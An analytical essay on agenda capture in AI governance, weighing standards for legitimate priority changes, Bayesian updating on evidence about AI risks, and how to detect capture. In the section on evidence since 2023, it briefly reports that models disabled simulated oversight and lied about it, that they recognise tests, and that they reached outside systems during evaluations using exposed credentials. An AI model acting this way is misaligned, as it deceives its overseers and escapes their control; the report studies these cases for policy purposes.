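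An organization can change its purpose without being unfaithful to it. It can amend its charter by the agreed method, tell its members before they next pay, and offer to return money that donors gave for the old purpose. Breaking a promise is sometimes justified, but the organization still owes the people who relied on the promise at least an explanation.

### Can latecomers reset the agenda?

Many governments, including many of those at the UN dialogue in Geneva, took no part in the early meetings on AI safety. If they now want more attention to development and access, the early participants may feel that newcomers are taking over. The newcomers can reply that nobody asked them what the original agenda should be.

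Goodin's argument gives them a strong case. A national fishing quota binds only that country's boats, but it also affects foreign crews who fish the same waters. Similarly, a few rich countries might agree on tests that all major AI companies adopt. Those tests would affect people in Nairobi who use the models, although Kenya had no vote. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) examine the narrower principle that only people subject to a law should vote on it. They conclude that it has serious difficulties and needs to be supplemented by the broader principle.

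The broader principle is especially inclusive for agendas, because almost anything could go on one and the choice of topics could therefore affect almost everyone. Goodin accepts that this would ideally mean giving virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. As this is impossible, he suggests international law that compensates people for the effects of decisions in which they had no say. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl saw the same problem when a Latin American friend half-seriously suggested that his people should vote in US elections.

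Anna Stilz, whose criticisms Fung and Gray summarise, thinks the principle could undermine self-determination, because people who share values and priorities should be able to govern themselves without outsiders diluting their decisions. This seems right for a group of countries that pool their own money to study loss of control. Other countries may ask them to consider the side effects but have no obvious right to redirect the research. The argument is much weaker for a summit that claims to speak for the world, or for a standards body whose rules affect everyone.

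Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a "tripwire". If a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to examine the decision more closely, though the remedy need not be a vote. For latecomers, the remedy could be a chance to propose topics and have the existing priorities reviewed. They would have a claim to reopen the agenda, but to change it they would still need to persuade the others or win under fair rules.

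Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests. On that approach, low-income countries might deserve extra weight on access to computing power, since they have the least of it, but they wouldn't get extra weight on extinction, which would kill everyone. Future generations, like low-income countries, were absent at the founding, and they will be absent from every later meeting too. So a principle that admits latecomers because of what they stand to lose doesn't clearly favour development over catastrophic risk.

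Governments may also ask for things their citizens don't want. Terry Macdonald, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, observes that governments are often more beholden to multinational companies than to local people, and wants affected residents to have a direct say. A minister's request for data centres is therefore limited evidence of what the public wants.

Well-meaning outsiders can also overlook the harm their priorities may cause. Fung and Gray describe a Gates Foundation programme of about $100 million that supported AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal deaths rose. The causes are disputed, but some critics argue that the programme's higher pay drew health workers away from basic care. People who used basic care clinics were well placed to notice if nurses were leaving, but they had little say in the programme.

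### A worked example: moving thirty staff

Imagine a public testing body with 100 staff, 50 of whom study loss of control. Its director reassigns 30 of those 50, moving 15 to study AI-assisted fraud and 15 to work on access by checking whether models are usable in languages that developers neglect.

To apply the expected-harm standard, suppose that in their new jobs the thirty would prevent harm about as bad as 40 deaths a year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only those people, the thirty would do as much good in their old jobs if each year's work cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 200 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the answer depends on judgement. If we also count 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the threshold falls to 4 in 10<sup>23</sup>, and almost any contribution would justify leaving them where they were. Either way, the loss from moving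 them depends on what they would have achieved that the remaining twenty, and researchers elsewhere, will not. If another institute already runs the same tests, the loss may be close to zero.

From the point of view of rights, it matters who benefits. Pensioners who lose their savings to voice-cloning fraud have a strong claim, particularly if their banks won't refund them, and so do people who can't use a public service because its chatbot barely understands their language. A company that wants free product testing doesn't have a strong claim. We would also want to estimate how much danger losing control of AI poses to each person now alive, since a large enough danger would outweigh the fraud victims' claims.

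To apply the democratic standard, we look at the body's statute and any instructions from ministers. A law about "serious harm from AI" probably covers fraud but may not cover language access. If the law lets the director set priorities, the move is within the mandate, though it could still be arbitrary. If it reserves such changes for the minister, the director needed permission.

A fair procedure would have required the director to publish the reasons for the decision and, ideally, to hear first from fraud victims, speakers of neglected languages and loss-of-control researchers. It would also help to know what could reverse the decision. If a model escaped from a test next month and the director refused to reconsider, the promise to revise the priorities would be hard to believe.

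Both new projects fit a founding charter to make AI safe for the public, as long as the language tests look for unsafe answers as well as poor grammar. Neither fits a charter to prevent loss of control. We would also need to know what the body told its staff and funders, because specialists who left better-paid jobs to work on loss of control may have relied on a promise that isn't in the charter.

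All five standards could support the move if another institute had taken over the loss-of-control tests, the new work mostly helped poor people, the law and charter allowed it, and the director had consulted widely and published honest reasons. They would all count against it if the language testing was really unpaid marketing for a sponsor, done in secret and against the statute, while important safety tests stopped.

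In a harder version, the law allows the move, the procedure is fair and the victims are poor, but the charter promised the abandoned research and nobody else will do it. The mandate and procedure favour the director, and so may rights if the danger to each living person is small. The founding purpose counts against the move, as does expected harm if we include future people. A critic who calls this capture has to explain why those two standards should outweigh the others, and show that a stronger partner's power caused the change. The director can't settle the matter by citing the statute, because the critic may accept that the move was lawful and still think it wrong.

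### What people can say without a shared standard

No test that ranks priorities can be neutral between these standards, because they rank some agendas differently. *The ethical canary*, a paper on priorities in healthcare, points out that reasonable people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so even fair procedure, which looks like the best candidate, isn't neutral. Democratic voting has a similar problem because, as Goodin observes, a group can't vote on its membership until someone has decided who gets to vote.

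Measuring severity also involves moral judgements. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts a million deaths and a $100 billion loss at the same level, a judgement many people would reject. The scale also has no category for harm to AI systems themselves, and experts found that risk hard to rate.

People who share none of the five standards can still object if a body deceives them, breaks its own rules or acts for reasons it would not state publicly. These objections rely on honesty and rule-keeping, which aren't perfectly neutral values, but almost every public body claims to respect them.

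American courts sometimes work this way. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered the Trump administration's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The administration said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the law allowed such a question, but rejected the explanation as contrived and sent the decision back. Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, discusses this case together with one about ending protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children. In the second case, he sees officials as avoiding responsibility for a choice by claiming that the law required it.

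Both kinds of evasion could occur in AI governance. A summit host might cut a session on testing at a sponsor's request and tell members that there wasn't enough time. An institute might say that its ministry had ordered a change when the ministry had only suggested it. Members who disagree about whether a change was good can agree that they deserved the true reason, because they couldn't challenge the decision properly without it.

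Secrecy is not always suspicious, though. An institute may have good reason to hide which weakness in a model it is studying, because criminals could use the information. It can still say publicly that it is withholding details for security, whereas an institute that dropped a test because a sponsor's model kept failing could hardly make that reason public.

These objections don't establish capture on their own, because officials also lie to protect good policies or to hide their own mistakes. They would also miss some cases. A body could follow its rules and truthfully announce that it had changed its agenda because its main funder threatened to leave. Its critics would then have to argue that the old priorities were better.

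## When does new evidence about AI risk justify new priorities?

A body that changes its priorities will often say that the evidence has changed. That can be true without justifying the new priorities, because the evidence may be too weak to support so large a change or may have appeared only after the decision. To judge whether the change is justified, we need to know how much the evidence should change a probability, and how much the new probability should change what people work on.

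### How evidence changes a probability

Updating means revising a probability given new evidence. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that a new model can help an amateur make a weapon, so your odds are 1 to 1. A test then gives a result that is four times as probable if the model can help as if it can't. Your odds become 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that the model can help.

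Someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 should end with 4 to 99, or about 4%, after the same test. The two of you can both reason correctly from the same result and still disagree, so continued disagreement isn't a sign that anyone is ignoring the evidence. A result that is equally probable under both explanations shouldn't change anyone's odds, however alarming it sounds. For example, if a company would advertise its model as dangerously powerful whether or not it was, the advertisement isn't evidence about the danger.

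### How a changed probability changes the work

Effort should move to the area where one more unit of work, such as a year of a researcher's time, would prevent the most harm. A risk can therefore shrink and still deserve the most attention, if more work on it would prevent more harm than the same work elsewhere.

Here is an example with illustrative numbers. A catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. One unit of work cuts that chance from 1% to 0.99%, so it prevents (1% − 0.99%) × 1,000 = 0.1 units of harm. One unit of work on present harms prevents 0.05. On these numbers, the next researcher should work on preventing the catastrophe.

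Now suppose new evidence lowers the chance of catastrophe. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance is 0.5%, so shifting to present harms does more good only below that point. At 0.7%, work on the catastrophe still prevents 0.07 units, so the shift would do less good even though the risk has fallen by almost a third. At 0.2%, work on the catastrophe prevents only 0.02 units, so the shift would do more good.

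A shift can also be justified when the risk hasn't changed, for example because of a change in tractability, meaning how much difference the work makes. If models became so good at recognising tests that a unit of testing cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1/250 of its current value, that unit would prevent 0.04, less than the 0.05 prevented by a unit of work on present harms. Before shifting, the body should ask whether some other kind of work on the same risk would do better. A new way to detect fraud might also justify a shift by tripling the value of work on present harms to 0.15.

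Another reason is neglect. People usually do the most useful projects first, so the hundredth researcher on a problem adds less than the first. If several other institutes start testing for the same danger, one more tester might cut the risk by only a 300th of its size, preventing about 0.03. These diminishing returns also limit how far a shift should go. As staff move to present harms, those who stay can keep the most useful projects, while the newcomers must take on less useful ones. The body should stop moving people when the next unit of work would achieve the same in both areas.

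The figure of 1,000 depends on a moral judgement. Someone who counts future people might put the harm from the catastrophe at a million, which would lower the break-even point from 0.5% to 0.0005%. Hardly any study could show that the risk was that small, so new evidence about the risk would almost never lead this person to switch to present harms. The rule also assumes the expected-harm standard. People who judge an agenda by rights or a legal mandate may accept the rule only for choices that those standards don't settle.

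### Four checks on a claimed update

The evidence must lower the estimated value of the old work or raise that of the new work, so a body can't justify cutting its cyberattack tests by citing a rise in cyberattacks. Evidence that present harms have grown can be enough even without evidence that catastrophe is less likely, but only if the growth means that work on those harms now achieves more. In the example, that work would have to prevent more than 0.1 units to justify the move.

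A shift in priorities has to be proportionate to the change in the estimated risk. Halving a 1% risk takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about two, but that evidence must bear on the whole risk. A study of one route to catastrophe may greatly change the estimate for that route but barely change the total. People also disagree about how much we can learn about the world from an experiment. For example, a jump in test scores should move the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan less than most people, since they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace of AI's effects.

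Evidence can explain a decision only if the people deciding had it at the time. A study that appears six months later may show that they guessed right, but it can't have been their reason. A forecast counts if they had it before they decided. If researchers had documented a harm for years and a governance body acted only in the month a new sponsor arrived, the body should explain why the evidence hadn't been enough before.

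The heads of government who called for control of frontier models in September 2026 pass the timing check. Martin (2026) noted that month, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer.

The last check is whether contrary evidence would have moved the agenda back. Your probability before a study should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If the risk is now 1% and a study has an even chance of raising it to 1.4%, the other result must lower it to 0.6%. The two movements need not be equal. If there is a 10% chance of a frightening result that would raise the risk to 1.9%, a reassuring result should lower it only to 0.9%. But a reassuring result must lower the estimate somewhat, so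 a body that counts frightening results and dismisses reassuring ones isn't updating on the evidence.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a body would have set different priorities had the evidence been different. They can check whether it named in advance the results that would change its mind, and whether it has ever reversed a shift after new evidence undercut it. A body that has done neither may still be sincere, but others have little reason to rely on its account.

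### What the evidence has shown since 2023

In 2023, the case for putting catastrophic risk first relied mostly on argument and a few odd incidents. Bing Chat, which Microsoft released that February, sometimes threatened its users (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*), but it couldn't act on the threats. In 2024, members of the US Congress opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic harms partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused them.

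The governments at Bletchley had meanwhile commissioned a regular review of the science. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence on loss of control was mixed. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, in particular because they couldn't work reliably on long tasks without help. But models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal at all costs had also disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

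That review covers evidence from before December 2025, and its reassuring half looks dated after the incidents of summer 2026. According to Martin, most of the models that reached outside systems did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents are therefore better evidence that models can go beyond the limits of a test than that they are highly skilled hackers. This evidence supports more work on containing and overseeing models, and on tests that a model can't easily recognise.

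Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 review to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a UN scientific panel. It therefore omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, but the omission is not a finding that those harms have shrunk. The present harms it still covers give some support to work on present problems. Criminals' use of AI for fraud and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain scarce. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

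#### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the position was much the same on 3 November.

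Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without tiring. Some of these attacks may have replaced manual ones, so the total number of attacks may not have risen as much. Still, the forecast was right about the direction, and a body that had waited for attacks to rise would have had almost no time to prepare.

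None of the weaknesses were new, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is evidence about tractability as well as risk, and it supports helping organisations with routine security, perhaps above all in low-income countries, which have few incident response teams. It gives weaker support to work on catastrophic risk, since criminals breaking into neglected systems is far from a catastrophe. But it does show that people will delegate real attacks to AI agents, and the agency is increasingly worried about what those agents can do. In December it said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculus for every organisation.

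#### Biological weapons

Evidence on biological weapons has been more mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that one model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

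*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

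So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, so it had about a 27% chance of missing one. If AI made no difference, the chance of finding no significant effect would be about 95%. That finding is therefore about 3.5 times (0.95 / 0.27) as likely if AI made no difference as if it tripled the odds. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put about 22% on the tripling. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the same calculation for a doubling gives a ratio of about 1.5, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 40%.

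There were also signs that AI helped a little. The AI group got further through most tasks. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit can be much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

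The trial therefore supports worrying somewhat less about amateurs doing laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes, and it falls far short of justifying a general shift away from catastrophic risk. If amateurs with AI accounted for a fifth of the 1% risk in the worked example, and the trial halved the estimate for that fifth, the total would fall to 0.9%, still well above the break-even point of 0.5%.

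#### Jobs for young people

The evidence that AI is already affecting work has grown stronger, though it remains hard to interpret. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

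Employment of young people had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations more exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the others, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The 19% is the gap between these two groups and is larger than the fall in jobs. The gap seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace human tasks.

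Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. But it persists when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

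This supports giving more attention to entry-level jobs, starting with better monitoring and trials of training schemes. Bengio and colleagues caution that studies of retraining have had mixed results, so more work on a growing problem may not help. The employment data don't show whether catastrophe has become less likely, so they can't justify dismissing that risk. A body that moved to labour issues in 2024 couldn't have relied on these findings, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025.

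### When demands for evidence cause delay

Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence can itself distort priorities. It favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Past data may also give no warning of a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

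AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. Selective disclosure also weakens the reassuring results that companies do publish. Suppose a safe model has an 80% chance of passing a test and a dangerous one has a 40% chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety. If the company runs the test three times and publishes only the best result, a safe model will pass at least once 99% of the time and a dangerous one 78% of the time, so the published pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

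Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should act to get the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it makes a labelling rule more useful. They list fifteen measures that would produce information, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the only one of the fifteen that Britain had in February 2025 was its AI institute.

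The worked example supports the idea that looking for evidence can be very valuable. If a body has 100 units of work and sees an even chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.2%, its best estimate is 0.6%. It should then put everyone on the catastrophe, which prevents an expected 6 units of harm. If it learned the true risk first, it would prevent 10 units in the high-risk case and, by switching to present harms, 5 in the low-risk case, an average of 7.5. A study that quickly settled the question could therefore use up to 20 of the 100 units without reducing the harm the body expects to prevent that year.

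One reply is that the historical examples all involve dangers that turned out to be real. They show that industries sometimes demand evidence in bad faith, but we would also need to count the cases where people asked for more evidence and the danger proved small. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by seventeen researchers that called for "evidence-based" policy, because five of the researchers hadn't listed their ties to companies. That is a good reason to read the article carefully. But the researchers asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which, despite the tone of the dispute, is close to what Casper and colleagues concede about substantive regulation.

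Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed. Companies may find fifteen reporting duties burdensome, and may fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first concern by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this. That answer depends on keeping small developers out of the rules, for example by applying them only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Their answer to the second concern is convincing, since if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended.

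The objection also applies to risks that aren't catastrophic. Casper and colleagues quote an adviser who saw no massive evidence of discrimination by AI, although subtle bias is much harder to measure than open insults. An institute that confines itself to "demonstrable risks", as US officials put it in 2025, could overlook subtle bias as easily as loss of control. The objection is therefore a reason to look for evidence on both, but it doesn't settle which should come first. But if researchers with good access search for a danger and don't find it, they should lower their estimate of the risk. The more likely their search was to find the danger if it existed, the more they should lower it.

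Governments can withhold evidence as well. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In it, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the work independently. If officials later changed their priorities because of a secret result, assessors with security clearance could at least confirm that the result existed before the decision and showed what the officials said it did.

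## What evidence would show that an agenda was captured?

A body that changed its priorities on poor evidence may have made a mistake. Cary Coglianese notes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also lead to policies that favour some interests over others. A critic who shows that a change was unjustified therefore still has to show that a stronger partner caused it.

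### The three requirements

Carpenter and Moss think that a critic who alleges capture should do three things. The critic should give an account of the public interest that opponents could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards a special interest. The critic should also show that the special interest sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A critic who can't do all three should be careful about what they claim the evidence establishes.

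For an AI agenda, the critic can compare the old and new priorities by a chosen standard, such as expected harm or the body's mandate. Agenda capture doesn't require intent, so the critic need only show that the partner's power caused an appreciable part of the shift. Suppose a summit cuts its sessions on loss of control from six to two, but would have cut them to five anyway because it was short of rooms. The partner then accounts for three of the four lost sessions, which is clearly an appreciable part.

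Carpenter and Moss find that critics very often leave out what the industry did, presumably because it is hard to document, and instead rely on evidence that it benefited or had a motive. Benefit proves little because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. AI agendas also create winners. Compulsory testing brings work to testing firms, a programme on access helps companies that rent out computing power, and rules on discrimination create jobs for auditors.

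A policy that survives because nobody powerful opposes it is weak evidence of capture. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could also have lasted because of inertia, public support or the many ways to block change in American politics.

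Motive is even easier to find than benefit. Carpenter and Moss quote a character of the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Their main example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads would satisfy the public while doing very little. He expected it to see things increasingly the railroads' way as it got older, and so become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

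Olney's letter is good evidence of what one well-connected lawyer hoped the commission would do, though scholars have often cited it as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Olney was making a prediction, and a historian would have to study the commission's decisions and the reasons for them to find out whether he was right. Similarly, if an AI company's leaked memo described a new institute as potentially useful to the company, we would learn something about the company but would still need the institute's own records to tell whether it had been captured.

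The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Critics had argued at length that its rules harmed the public. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed how the board used its discretion and said that regulators in general had been heavily influenced by the firms they supervised. But he was summarizing a pattern across many agencies. He didn't identify what the airlines had done or which decisions would have been different without their influence, and Carpenter and Moss think proof of this remains elusive.

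### Why influence, benefit and harm are hard to show

Coglianese explains why each part of a capture claim is difficult to prove. We can observe lobbying, but to show influence we have to estimate what officials would have done without it. If a company met officials eleven times before they rewrote a declaration, the meetings influenced the new text only if the officials would otherwise have written something else.

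It can also be unclear whether an industry benefited. Suppose lobbying cuts what a rule costs the industry from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. The industry is better off than under the original proposal, but much worse off than with no rule at all. Critics should therefore say what they are comparing the result with. An AI company that gets a compulsory test replaced by a voluntary one has gained relative to the draft, even if it would have preferred no test.

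Even when an industry influenced a decision and benefited from it, the public may not have lost anything. Lobbying sometimes only prevents a regulator from imposing costs far out of proportion to the benefits. In AI governance, a company might persuade an institute to drop a test that was expensive and didn't work.

Researchers have often found that an agency's decisions match what the industry wanted. But according to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013), few have shown that capture caused the match. The agency may have been representing people who had a right to be heard, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

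Susan Webb Yackee's *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by an outside group, so influence is necessary for capture but not sufficient. This standard is more demanding than asking whether a partner caused an appreciable part of a shift. It would be too demanding for an agenda as a whole, since a partner can do serious damage by removing one important item and leaving the rest alone. But the distinction between influence and control suggests checking whether the partner ever failed to get what it wanted. If an institute rejected half of a company's proposals, including some that the company cared about a great deal, the company probably wasn't in control.

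### Is the standard of proof too high?

Perhaps capture is hard to prove because it is rare. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, writes that there is little solid evidence for the classic kind, in which small, well-organised groups systematically beat the general public. Widely shared interests often do well, for instance in environmental and consumer protection, and concentrated interests sometimes lose badly. Engstrom thinks that cultural capture, on closer examination, starts to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators are captured to some degree, but they too find little credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture.

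A demanding test for capture will miss real cases. Carpenter and Moss admit that theirs will, but they accept this because they believe false accusations are currently much more common than missed cases. They may be right about American regulators, whose critics have alleged capture for decades. It is less clear for AI bodies, many of which are new and publish little about how they make decisions.

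Engstrom also suggests that researchers may have been looking for capture in the wrong place. When American agencies make rules, they must announce them and let people comment, which makes favours harder to hide. Engstrom worries more about smaller decisions, such as whether to enforce a rule in a particular case. One example is which lawsuits the Justice Department joins when private citizens sue over fraud against the government. Until Engstrom built a large dataset of these cases, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall picture of its role in them.

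In AI governance, the equivalent small decisions include which test an institute runs next, whom a summit invites to speak, and which topic is cut between two drafts. Capture, if it occurs, may well be easier to find in records of these decisions than in a published strategy. If a body keeps those records secret, finding no evidence of capture should hardly reassure anyone, because the search would probably have missed it anyway.

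How much evidence we need should also depend on what we plan to do in response. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify asking a summit to publish its drafts. Closing an institute or leaving a coalition requires much stronger evidence, because those steps also end whatever good the body was doing.

### What to look for in an AI agenda

Carpenter complains in ProMarket that nobody has settled on the warning signs of capture. He likes a proposal to give the job of looking for it to inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within government, but he worries that they are too busy. An international summit or a private coalition usually has no such investigator, so members, journalists and researchers have to rely on the records they can get. The following records are likely to be the most useful.

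If a body changed its priorities for legitimate reasons, its documents from before the decision should mention those reasons, such as a new risk or another institute taking over the work. If the body was captured, we would expect the reasons to appear after the decision, or to keep changing as critics refute them. Reasons written down late are only weak evidence of capture, though, because busy organisations often decide first and write up their reasons later.

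Comparing drafts can show who wrote a passage. An honest body may well borrow text from a partner, especially if it has a tiny staff and the partner knows the subject. But it should also edit what it borrows, take suggestions from others and reject some of the partner's. Capture is more likely if the body adopts a long passage unchanged, including details that help only the partner. For example, a definition of "frontier model" might include a threshold that excludes the partner's main product.

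A partner that pays half of a body's budget has power over it, but may not have used that power. If the change was legitimate, we would expect the body to have decided on it before the money arrived, or the money to have come without conditions on the agenda. A condition imposed shortly before the change is much stronger evidence of capture than the size of the grant. It also helps to know whether the body has ever turned down the partner's money, and whether other funders would have paid for the old priorities.

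One kind of evidence is what the technical staff thought of the change and how managers treated their views. If the change was honest, managers should have asked the people who know the subject and answered their objections, even if some still disagreed. If the agenda was captured, managers are more likely to have ignored the staff or avoided asking them. Staff also have their own interests. Researchers on loss of control would probably oppose even a fair cut to their programme, so it would be stronger evidence of capture if the fraud specialists, who stood to gain, opposed it too.

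Agreement among experts can also be misleading. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the economist Luigi Zingales on whether special interests capture academic economists. If they do, regulators who rely on those economists could serve the special interests without being corrupt themselves. An AI institute could have the same problem if one company had trained or funded most of the specialists it consults.

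A body's choice of what to cut can be evidence of capture, though a cut alone is not, since a new priority has to displace something. A body acting on the merits should cut the work that was achieving least for its cost, or that others could easily take over. Suppose an institute needs to save a fifth of its budget and ends only its tests of the sponsor's models, though these were cheap and had found serious faults. Capture would explain that choice much better than a concern for efficiency.

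If a body follows a new agenda because of a partner's power, its old agenda should start to return once the partner leaves. A body that was persuaded should keep the new priorities. But a body may also abandon work it believes in because it can no longer pay for it, and a captured agenda may last for years after the partner leaves because the body has hired people to carry it out. The partner's departure is therefore most informative when the body has enough money for either agenda and can easily reassign its staff.

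### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to explain a single event by comparing rival explanations against detailed evidence of how the event came about. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, judges the strength of a test by whether the explanation's prediction is certain, meaning it must come true if the explanation is right, and whether it is unique, meaning it would be very surprising for it to come true if the explanation were wrong.

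A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being in town doesn't make him guilty. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A witness seeing the suspect with a smoking gun just after the shot is close to proof of guilt, but a suspect seen without a gun may still be guilty.

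For an AI agenda, a good hoop test is whether the body knew what the partner wanted before it made its decision. Suppose the body would have known in 98% of cases of capture and 70% of cases of honest change. If capture and honest change start out equally likely, learning that the body knew raises the probability of capture only to 58%, while learning that it didn't know lowers the probability to about 6%.

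A letter that makes money conditional on the change is stronger evidence of capture. Suppose a search would find such a letter in 20% of captured bodies and 2% of honest ones. Finding one would raise the probability of capture from 50% to 91%. Finding none would lower it only to about 45%, because a search would find no letter in most captured bodies either.

How strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim can depend on background knowledge. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife proves that he planned to injure the horse if it is extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, but only suggests it if this is just a little odd. Similarly, a company lawyer's presence at a drafting meeting is strong evidence of capture if no outsider had ever attended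 one, but very weak evidence if outsiders always do.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) argues that the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, so researchers don't need to sort evidence into types. It recommends estimating the likelihood ratio directly, by imagining that each explanation is true in turn and asking how surprising the evidence would be.

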